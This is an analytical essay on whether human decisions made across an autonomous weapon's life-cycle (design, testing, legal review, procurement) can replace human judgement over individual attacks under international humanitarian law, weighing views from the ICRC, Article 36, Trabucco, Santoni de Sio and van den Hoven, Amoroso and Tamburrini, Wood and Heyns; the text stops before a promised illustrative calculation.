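# Can human control over a weapon's life-cycle replace human control over attacks?

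## Autonomous weapons, the life-cycle and the question of substitution

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. States have debated such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, such as mines and blinding lasers. In those debates, governments increasingly describe human control as something exercised across a weapon's whole life-cycle, from research and design through testing and purchase to use on the battlefield. If so, people exercise much of that control years before an attack, which raises the question of how much is left for those present when the attack takes place.

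In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopted a longer definition of them by consensus, which Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers any combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it excludes a drone that fires only when its distant pilot picks a target, but a weapon can meet it without artificial intelligence, as Anews notes in an explainer on the talks. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), also specified that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has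 set the parameters of its targets. This matters here because much of early control consists of setting parameters in advance.

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, their targets include missiles, radars and warships, and the weapons are generally used in places without civilians and often under human supervision (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). The ICRC also says these limits are loosening.

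### After activation

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as weapons in which sensor processing takes the place of human input. One example would be an uncrewed aircraft that circles over a stretch of road and strikes armoured vehicles. Its engineers give it a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings it is to treat as a target, such as a heat pattern typical of armoured fighting vehicles. An officer enters an area and a time limit and launches it. The aircraft's software then compares sensor readings with the profile, and the aircraft attacks when a reading matches closely enough, without anyone first looking at that particular vehicle.

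The officer has chosen a target description, a place and a period. Which object meets that description, and exactly when and where, depends on who happens to drive there. A gunner who aims at one tank, by contrast, knows which object he is attacking, even if he misses.

The officer knows less as the weapon's area and time of operation increase. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, argued in a background paper for a 2016 CCW meeting that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less predictability and therefore less control. After launch, people and vehicles come and go in ways that no one could foresee, and the commander's own purpose may change. The surroundings also matter, since a wide patch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. Moyes grants that no weapon's effects are entirely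 predictable, so the difference is one of degree, but it can become very large over a long enough flight.

A match with the profile also does not settle whether the object is a lawful target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks, military radars and warships, which are military by nature, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. A sensor tuned to the bus would return much the same readings in both periods, so someone has to find out, close to the time of the strike, how the bus is being used.

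### The life-cycle, stage by stage

A weapon's life-cycle consists of research, design, development, testing, legal review, procurement, training, deployment, use, modification and retirement. Different people make decisions at each stage.

In research, scientists and the ministries or firms that pay them choose which methods of sensing and recognition to pursue. In design, engineers choose the kind of system and set the software limits within which it will operate. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that designers decide how the system should respond to unexpected surroundings. For the aircraft over the road, someone at this stage picks the heat sensor, draws up the profile and decides whether the officer can call the aircraft back. In development, engineers turn the plans into a working machine. If the software learns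 from examples, they also choose those examples, which affects which civilian vehicles it will later mistake for armour.

Testers decide the conditions in which to try the weapon, such as the weather, the roads and the amount of civilian traffic. Government lawyers carry out the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. They have to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty runs from study to adoption, so they may do their work before the testers, after them, or both. Procurement officials decide what to demand of the supplier and whether to buy the weapon. In a note for a March 2026 side event that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists on its website, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase at which officials specify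 how people and machine will interact. It puts legal review and assurance in the same phase, which suggests that the stages are only loosely separate in practice.

After purchase, instructors and commanders decide what operators must know about the weapon's abilities and limits. At deployment, a campaign planner decides whether to bring the weapon into a given theatre, which might be an empty desert or a city, and with what permissions. In use, a commander sets the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. An operator activates the weapon and, if there is a working link, watches it and can stop it. Engineers and officials may later modify the weapon, for instance with new recognition software, and must then judge whether the change is large enough to need a fresh review. At retirement, officials decide when to withdraw the weapon and what happens to the stock.

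Early control means the human decisions made before anyone assigns the weapon to a mission, chiefly in design, testing, legal review and procurement. Control in use means the decisions people make when they plan a mission, activate the weapon and carry out an attack. The distinction is one of timing, but timing does not separate them cleanly. A software update between two missions is not control in use for either, yet it may change what the weapon strikes on the next. Sari points to a harder case, a network of sensors, processing software and launchers in which the component that spots a target and the one that strikes it may vary with circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to say beforehand which combination will make up the weapon. Testers and lawyers can examine the components and some of the combinations, but perhaps never the one that ends up attacking.

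### Three rules for attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. According to the ICRC, any use of force must satisfy rules that include distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever the technology.

Distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. An object's status can change because it may depend on where the object is or how the enemy uses it, and on whether attacking it would bring a military advantage at the time.

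Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule gives no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to weigh them. A strike on the same tank with the same warhead may be proportionate on an empty road but not beside a crowded market.

The people who plan or decide on an attack must take what the law calls precautions in attack. They must verify targets, minimise civilian harm (for example, through their choice of weapon and method) and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

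Moyes argues that all of these rules are addressed to people. A machine that fires at certain heat patterns is running a process, not applying the rule of distinction, and a commander must anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the planned attack is lawful. People who accept this can still disagree about how long before a strike the commander may make that judgement, and how many strikes a single judgement may cover.

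### Control or judgement

The organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. The term refers to the contested standard that people must understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as theirs. According to Trabucco's summary of the report, meaningful human control had three elements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why a system has suggested a given object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

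Moyes later derived the requirement from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, exercises no real control. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold between token and substantial involvement. Moyes admits that it leaves this threshold undefined; he wanted states to work out the details. The second premise is easy to overlook in later debates. The organisation that coined the term never held that a human finger on the trigger was enough, and in its full formula it called for control "over individual attacks".

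Some states prefer other terms to "human control". The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, refers to "appropriate human judgment". Moyes objected to "appropriate" because it lets the human role vary with the weapon and the setting, and he wanted a general standard. An officer can also exercise judgement by launching a weapon that nobody can steer or recall afterwards, whereas "control" suggests something that continues after launch. Trabucco probably identifies the practical motive, which is that armed forces lose the speed they wanted from autonomy if a person must authorise every engagement. She also reads the law of armed conflict as nowhere explicitly requiring human control.

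Other governments defend their freedom of action more directly. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye, in another automatic United Nations transcript, denies that the experts' references to control and human judgement create any legal standard beyond existing IHL. Moyes suspected that some diplomats also disliked a formula that had not come from states. Drafts in the UN talks combined the rival terms in one phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose content varies with the circumstances of use.

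### Substitute or complement

Trabucco opens her article with an imagined strike. A Reaper drone with AI software detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left, without having received an approval or a refusal, and kills six non-combatants. The public argument afterwards is about whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco considers this the wrong question because it leaves out the developers and the campaign planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas.

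Trabucco has a point, because somebody decided long before the strike that the drone could fire without an answer from the operator, and that choice probably did more to cause the deaths than anything the operator did in fifteen seconds. But no designer could have known that six non-combatants would be in the path of that strike. If the software had treated silence as a refusal, the six would have lived, but still nobody would have established whether the attack was lawful. Trabucco herself does not say that any one stage of the life-cycle, or all of them together, amounts to meaningful human control.

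The question is whether human decisions made before a weapon is assigned to a mission can make human decisions about particular attacks unnecessary, especially decisions about who is a civilian and who is a combatant, and about how civilian harm weighs against military advantage. Early control is a substitute for control in use if it makes that later control unnecessary, and a complement if it only makes it possible or improves it.

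Much of the confusion in the debate comes from running together three claims, which the words influence, necessity and sufficiency keep apart.

Hardly anyone disputes the influence claim, which is that decisions made early in a weapon's life-cycle affect what happens in attacks. Moyes puts predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among his elements of control, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the removal of references to design and development among the changes that weakened the experts' final report.

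Necessity is the claim that people cannot control a weapon in use unless others have properly carried out the earlier stages of its life-cycle. The ICRC takes this view in its working paper, calling requirements for realistic testing and adequately reliable target identification "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". The claim is hard to dispute, because an officer who does not know what an autonomous aircraft will identify as an armoured vehicle cannot foresee what it will hit, however carefully they launch it. One can argue about how much testing a simple weapon needs without disputing that it needs some.

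The dispute is over sufficiency, the claim that with good enough early control, nobody needs to judge the particular attack. This claim does not follow from the others. Early control can be necessary without being sufficient, just as a surgeon needs sterile instruments but must still decide where to cut.

Those who support the view that life-cycle control is sufficient tend to do so only in part. Trabucco leans towards it, arguing that little suggests the law also requires meaningful human control over a weapon that has passed its legal review. Türkiye claims less. It denies that the experts' text requires constant direct control at every phase of use, which leaves room for a duty to judge each attack before launch. Moyes rejects the view on principle. He argues that saying engineers can program the necessary judgement into the machine means abandoning the case-by-case assessment on which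 the rules depend, however well the machine performs.

A defender of early control can use Moyes's premise against him. If an operator who approves whatever the screen shows exercises no real control, a rule that requires this approval may protect nobody. This is a serious objection to a bad form of control in use, but it does not show that early control is enough. For that, the defender would have to show that the early decisions had already settled what the operator failed to settle. That looks least plausible for the bus and most plausible for a weapon that fires only at incoming missiles over an empty sea, where there may be little left to weigh.

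*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that the CCW's member states, which decide by consensus, agreed in November 2026 to elaborate an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not settle whether it will be binding, and *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reported that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

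## Whether a decision made in advance can count as meaningful control

### Programming as control

One argument for early control is that autonomous weapons do not make decisions at all. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, makes this argument, though the blog's posts do not state the ICRC's own position. The author describes an autonomous weapon as a computer running software that people wrote. Unless the weapon malfunctions, that software determines when it attacks and how it responds to changes around it. The author concludes that people control the weapon through the software, whether or not anyone is watching. A commander who uses such a weapon is therefore relying on a decision process that people defined earlier, rather than handing a decision to a machine. The author thinks this holds even for software that learns, because people also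 wrote the learning procedure.

This is a useful corrective, because "the machine decided" is a poor description of a strike that followed from an engineer's choice of sensor, and it can hide the engineer's role. But writing a rule is different from controlling everything that results from it. Someone who writes the rules of a lottery determines how the winner is drawn but does not choose the winner. Similarly, what the aircraft over the road attacks depends on its software and on who drives past, and its engineers determined only the software. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that knowing a system's rules is not enough to predict what it will do in surroundings as changeable as a city at war.

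The gap is wider when a weapon keeps learning after its programmers have finished with it. One reader of the blog post asked how programmers could control what it learns then. Someone, apparently the author, replied that developers would have to restrict in advance the behaviours a weapon could learn, and verify the result. They left open whether developers must anticipate every change or only keep the weapon within acceptable limits, and conceded that the answer could change the debate. Another reader raised what I take to be the central difficulty, which is whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to a finding that a particular object is a military objective.

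The engineer decided that objects with a certain heat pattern would count as targets, without judging whether this particular vehicle was a target that afternoon.

The author's final position is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The author defines meaningful control as using whatever human or technical measures will keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law, and says some attacks may need a great deal of direct human involvement. Programming is then one means of control among several, and whether it is enough depends on the attack.

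### Designers and planners

In her article for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco bases her case on more than software. She sees the many people who contribute to a weapon as a series of opportunities for control, which she looks for in design and development, in operational planning, and in the tactical phase when forces engage a target. Other writers on autonomous weapons often complain of "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a weapon that nobody can say who is responsible for what it does.

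Designers influence even the decisions they leave to others, because the way a screen presents information can affect an operator's judgement. An operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, although the two displays give the same information.

Trabucco's most persuasive point is that people pay too little attention to operational planning. A planner who sends a weapon to an empty desert or the open sea, rather than a city, removes most of its chances to confuse a civilian with a combatant. But the planner can do this only by knowing something about the theatre and who is in it. The engineer who designed the weapon knew neither, so the success of good planning is weak evidence for what design can do alone.

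Trabucco asks whether developers exercise meaningful control by setting a system's boundaries, but she does not answer. She allows that even all the stages of the life-cycle together might not amount to such control. For example, the designer of an aircraft may assume that planners will keep it away from towns, the planner may assume that its sensor can tell a troop carrier from a bus, and the operator may assume that both of them have done their jobs. Even if all three are competent, nobody has checked whether the sensor can make that distinction.

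An essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, goes further and claims that human control is greatest at the start of a weapon's life-cycle. It uses a framework from the standards body of the IEEE, an engineers' association. In this view, people have the most control during political decision-making, the first ideas and early research. Their control then shifts towards testing, assurance and training, and the weapon is most autonomous when in use.

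A decision made in advance does give control in one sense, over what kind of weapon exists. A ministry can cancel the aircraft or insist on a different sensor, and the officer who launches it can do neither. But the people with the most control of this kind know the least about any particular attack, and by the time someone knows where the attack will take place, it is too late to choose a different sensor.

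The essay supports the claim with an analogy to air accidents, where investigators first ask whether the user or the technology failed and then use records to find out who was at fault. This is a good model for finding defects but a worse one for judging attacks. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, but a strike that kills civilians may be lawful, and a strike may be unlawful even if every component worked. Investigators could use the aircraft's logs to confirm that a vehicle matched the profile, but not to establish that the harm to people standing near it was acceptable.

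### Criteria for the particular attack

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced meaningful human control, responded to a British military doctrine note that came close to treating early control as sufficient. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and the attack would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had appropriately assessed the principles of IHL. The Ministry of Defence expected practical difficulties, mainly with artificial intelligence and the cost of testing and certifying the software.

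The organisation replied that this treats distinction and proportionality as problems that engineers could solve in advance. Proportionality has no formula, so applying it takes a moral judgement each time. The organisation conceded that someone will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, but said that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". It therefore set out three elements of human control: information about the particular attack, a positive action to start it, and accountability for the outcome.

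Trabucco objects to each element. She thinks the information element adds nothing because the law already requires attackers to gather relevant information. A positive human action would qualify as meaningful control, in her view, but would reduce speed. She argues that accountability matters only after an attack and has no effect on how the weapon performs.

Her objection about information supports her opponents. If existing law already requires planners to learn about the target area and the likely effects, they must do so however well the weapon is designed. The loss of speed she points to is a real drawback, especially against incoming missiles, but it does not show that an earlier decision provides the same control. The element is also less demanding than it sounds. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, so a single launch against a column of tanks could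 satisfy the element. It excludes a weapon that carries out one attack after another when each needs its own timely assessment.

The objection to accountability is the weakest of the three. People who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to take more care beforehand, including when they design the weapon. Heather Roff and Moyes make much the same point in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

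Roff and Moyes give early decisions a large role in human control. They divide control into layers before, during and after the use of force, and even allow that another machine might intervene when events move too fast for a person. But they deny that predictable, reliable and transparent technology can secure human control by itself, since the user must also understand the purpose of the attack and the place where the weapon will operate. They require someone to start the weapon while that information is still current, and to do so at the tactical level, where forces fight particular engagements. If a general's orders for a campaign are too remote from an attack to count as control over it, an engineer's work on a target profile is certainly too remote as well.

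Whether a decision made in advance counts as meaningful control depends heavily on how large a single attack can be. Roff and Moyes admit that the law leaves partly open how much area and time one attack can cover. If a weapon could strike radars across a whole province and commanders could call this one attack, a single judgement would cover all of it, and requiring human control over each attack would mean very little. They therefore want the requirement for human control to limit how broadly "attack" can be defined.

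The words "over individual attacks" in the original formula had the same purpose. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without those words, so people could take it to mean control over weapon systems. An engineer can plausibly control a weapon system but can hardly control an attack that nobody has planned yet. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* kept the restriction and asked for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

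Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls such standards a ban in disguise. He points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that many anti-missile defences work without a person approving or watching each engagement, and that few people object to them. Some ordinary munitions also split into several warheads with separate targets, and whoever fires them cannot know the exact conditions at the time they split. If each hit counted as an individual attack, these weapons would fail the test too. This is a stronger objection to a strict reading of the formula than to Article 36's 2013 reading, which allowed several objects in one attack.

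Amoroso and Tamburrini try to avoid a single rule for all weapons by asking what the human is there to do, and they identify three functions.

The human must be a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. In tests, deliberately misleading inputs have led image-recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily have avoided. Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average could make a disastrous one that a soldier would have caught. A fail-safe is mainly useful for errors that engineers don't foresee, since they can remove the ones they do.

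The human must also provide a basis for accountability, so that a court can hold a person criminally responsible if the attack is a crime. And the human must exercise moral agency, so that someone capable of moral judgment makes the decisions about life and death.

Amoroso and Tamburrini decide how much human control a particular weapon needs using a five-level scale, slightly adapted from one by Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons. At the first level, which gives people the most control, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software selects and attacks targets under a supervisor with a veto. At the fifth, the weapon does everything after activation, following goals that people set beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini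 would require one of the first two levels unless states agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use, such as supervised defence against missiles. They reject the fifth unless the area and time are so limited that the targeting decisions can still be reliably traced to the operator.

Their examples show how narrow a decision they mean. If an officer fires a salvo at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate which tank each one hits, they regard the officer as having chosen the targets. They hesitate over the British Brimstone missile in the mode in which it searches a designated "kill box" for something to hit. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted, but has not picked one. An earlier version had only this mode. The Royal Air Force found it incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan and asked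 for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. Rules of engagement reflect policy as well as law, so this does not prove a general principle. It does show that an air force found the control exercised during design and purchase insufficient for a particular war.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to begin before a weapon is used. They would require designers to make a weapon's workings intelligible to its operators, and armed forces to teach operators its limits. Both duties are meant to ensure that operators are informed when they approve or veto an attack, so they complement control over attacks rather than replace it.

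### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a more permissive theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow from philosophical work on moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extend this idea to processes that run partly through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

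They call one condition "tracking". The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so robustly, so that its behaviour would have changed accordingly if the facts had been different. They illustrate this with an algorithm that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its tests by detecting something that only happened to accompany the targets in those tests.

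The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The decision that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash and still be responsible for it because of an earlier decision to drink.

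Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave more room for early control than Article 36, which requires a person near the attack who is informed about it and takes an action that starts it. They specify only how the system must relate to some human. The reasons it tracks may be those of a designer, a programmer or a legislator, and the person to whom its conduct is traced may have finished work long before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that control does not require someone close to the event in space or time.

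Suppose an engineer drew up the heat profile that the aircraft over the road uses to identify targets, eight years before it fires. She wanted it to destroy enemy armour and spare everyone else. The profile would probably have excluded a family car, so to that extent the aircraft tracks her reasons. But the aircraft might have fired at a bulldozer with an equally hot engine. It would also have fired at a tank whose crew were surrendering, or a tank beside a school bus, because nothing in the profile corresponds to surrender or to bystanders.

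The engineer could improve tracking by adding sensors or by simplifying the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians. The military equivalent is a desert with no bulldozers or school buses, where it does not matter that the aircraft cannot recognise them. The engineer could program the boundaries of such a desert into the software, but she could not know who would be living there eight years later, so somebody would have to check before launch.

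Tracing raises a different problem, because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The engineer understands the sensor better than anyone, but she may think of targets as the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike but may wrongly believe that the sensor can tell a tank from a bulldozer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this combination a responsibility gap. A life-cycle with capable people at every stage can therefore still fail their test. In practice, passing it requires better training for commanders and weapons that users can properly inspect.

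They concluded in 2018 that a robotic weapon of that time would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. They also warned that meaningful control does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, satisfies both conditions for meaningful control, so meeting them does not show that an attack is lawful.

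Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. A thermostat in his office does not respond to the fact that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold, but he still controls it, and if the colleague suffers, he has used it thoughtlessly. Grenades do not respond to moral reasons either. In his view, a weapon is under meaningful control if it extends the will of the person using it, which requires that person to know how it behaves and restrict its use accordingly.

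Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from heavy farm machinery. A competent commander could send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields, limit its area and flight time, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. He contrasts this commander with an officer who defers to a computer's list of recommended targets. The officer takes the last step before each strike but may have thought about it less than the commander did.

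This is the best argument for the view that a decision made before launch can count as meaningful control. But the person who launches the weapon makes these decisions during mission planning, a few hours before the strike, so they are already part of control in use. An engineer could not have made them, because they depend on information such as where the farmers are tonight. Wood also sets aside weapons that continue to learn in the field, whose behaviour an early decision-maker is least able to foresee.

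His concept of control is also undemanding. He says that somebody who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, but does so with gross negligence. That may be a fair use of the word, but if a person can have control without having considered anything, then proving that they had control does not prove that anyone judged the attack.

### Responsibility across many hands

Suppose the aircraft destroys a bus full of civilians, which would be a war crime if a soldier did it on purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why a prosecutor might find nobody to convict. A conviction under international criminal law requires intent or knowledge. The commander can say that the software made an error no one could have expected. Engineers, manufacturers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that they played a limited part in a complicated project, and that nobody can test a weapon against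 every possible battle.

The engineer is especially hard to prosecute because a prosecutor would have to prove what she intended years before the attack, and perhaps before the war had begun. An engineer who deliberately built a weapon to hunt civilians would be easier to prosecute, but that is not the usual concern. It is also hard to hold her liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. As Roff and Moyes explain, that doctrine requires effective control over subordinates, and she has no such control on the battlefield.

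One response is to hold the commander who launches the weapon responsible. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where they can establish that lethal force is permissible, and that a commander who uses one without establishing this is responsible. This works if the commander can predict what the weapon will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can do so with weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. If the enemy moves a radar next to a school in that time, the commander can claim, perhaps truthfully, that they could not have known. Tighter limits on time and place make this excuse less believable, so holding the commander responsible also depends on control in use.

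State responsibility offers a partial answer. Some writers propose that a state which deploys autonomous weapons should pay for all the civilian harm they cause, regardless of who was at fault. Victims would not have to work out which of the many people involved had made a mistake, and the cost might encourage ministries to pay for better testing. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace criminal law, which punishes individuals and publicly condemns what they did.

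They are right about the difference, though the comparison slightly overstates how accountable human soldiers are. A pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier also lacks criminal intent and may also escape conviction. But the pilot formed a belief about the bus, and a court can ask whether that belief was honest. With the aircraft, there may be no such belief to examine. Holding a state or even a developer liable would ensure that someone pays for the strike, but it would not show that anyone had judged it.

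### Killing without deliberation

Some opponents would object even if someone were answerable for every strike. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns separates whether autonomous weapons can target properly from whether they should. Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, calls human compliance with IHL "appallingly low" and would compare machines with real people rather than with perfection. Good early control could in principle produce a weapon that did well in that comparison.

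He would still forbid full autonomy against human beings, because he thinks it violates the rights to life and dignity. The user of an autonomous weapon is not only physically absent from the place where someone dies, as the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is, but also psychologically absent, since they don't decide on the spot to direct fire at anyone. Article 36 similarly asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, finds it disrespectful that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

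Early control cannot easily meet this objection. The engineer may have thought conscientiously about heat patterns, but she did not consider whether to kill these people. The ICRC blog post suggests that arguments from dignity, if they succeed, should support a requirement of human involvement that is separate from control. This separation is sensible, but it means that someone could accept that programming counts as control and still think it wrong to kill people that way.

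Burri answers that a machine that attacks a combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. But the complaint is about the people who send the machine.

A better reply is that armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not know who is in it. Wood argues that if control had to be direct or simultaneous with the killing, long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines would all be inherently wrong. He also describes a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

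The artillery example defeats the most demanding version of the dignity objection, which requires someone to think about each person before killing them. Most shelling would violate that requirement, and few opponents of autonomous weapons say that shelling violates dignity. But someone decided to shell that trench that morning, based on a belief about who was in it, and the soldier with the grenade made a decision about that building. Both attacks would therefore meet a less demanding requirement that someone deliberate about each attack, while an attack by an aircraft whose targets are determined only by a target profile and a long flight would not.

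Mines are a closer match, since a mine may kill months after the person who laid it has left, and that person may have known nothing about the victim. But they are a poor precedent for anyone who wants to show that such killing is unobjectionable. Anti-personnel mines are the clearest case of a weapon that kills people because of a decision made long before, and many states have banned them by treaty. Those states acted largely because of the harm to civilians, so the ban does not prove that the dignity objection is correct. Wood's own example is the anti-tank mine, which is easier to defend partly because few civilian vehicles would set it off.

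The remaining disagreement is about how much dignity should matter if autonomous weapons one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Heyns holds that people should not permit full autonomy even then. A critic can point out that the deliberation he wants to protect is mostly about the enemy soldiers being targeted, while the extra deaths from forbidding autonomy would be among nearby civilians, who might well prefer the more accurate weapon.

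## What the law requires someone to judge in a particular attack

The legal rules on attacks are narrower than the arguments about dignity, so it is easier to see how much of what they require an engineer or a ministry could settle beforehand. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, Articles 51 and 52 set out whom and what an attacker may target and prohibit disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take. The United States has never joined the treaty, but in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the American law professor Jensen (2020) treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as customary law, which binds all states.

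### What makes an object or a person a target

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So an attacker needs to know what the object is, how the enemy is using it or intends to use it, and what military advantage its loss would bring at that time.

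For a tank, an engineer can settle most of this years ahead. A tank contributes to military action by its nature, and it will not turn into a civilian vehicle between launch and strike. The engineer cannot settle in advance whether destroying it will offer a military advantage. A burned-out tank still has the shape of a tank, but hitting it again would probably gain nothing. This gap is small, and an error would often waste little more than a missile.

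A bus contributes to military action only through its use, while it carries troops, and a weapon's designers cannot know in advance when that will be. Article 52(3) makes the attacker's task harder, because if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Objects that qualify as military objectives by their purpose are harder still to judge, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends, for instance whether its forces are about to cross a particular bridge.

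The ICRC's legal position of December 2025 illustrates the difference with two target profiles. A profile based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and course is unlikely to match a merchant ship. A profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and in August 2026 it asked states to put such a limit back into the draft UN text.

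Engineers can settle the status of buses in advance only by designing the weapon never to attack them. This is legal, though it gives up some lawful targets. Early control can therefore satisfy the rule of distinction by excluding buses, but not by deciding in advance that they are targets.

People are the hardest targets to judge. An enemy soldier is normally a lawful target, but not once he has surrendered or his wounds have left him defenceless, and either change can happen within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier who is laying down his rifle to raise his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it and fire. There is also no single agreed way to surrender. Canada and the United States are among the states that take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender, so even software that recognised every white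 flag could not establish from the flag alone that a soldier was surrendering.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for his own profit, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, even though the theft would look the same on camera.

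Human soldiers also get these judgements wrong, and a gunner ten kilometres away cannot see raised hands. Article 41 of the protocol allows for this. It protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so a shell that kills an unseen wounded man does not necessarily break the rule. A defender of autonomous weapons can claim the same allowance, but the claim is weak if the aircraft was close enough to film the man with his hands up and his surrender went unrecognised only because nobody was looking. The ICRC adds that using such weapons against people in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

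### One recogniser in two places

Even for targets as stable as tanks, how well a weapon distinguishes depends on where someone uses it. The figures in the following calculation are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

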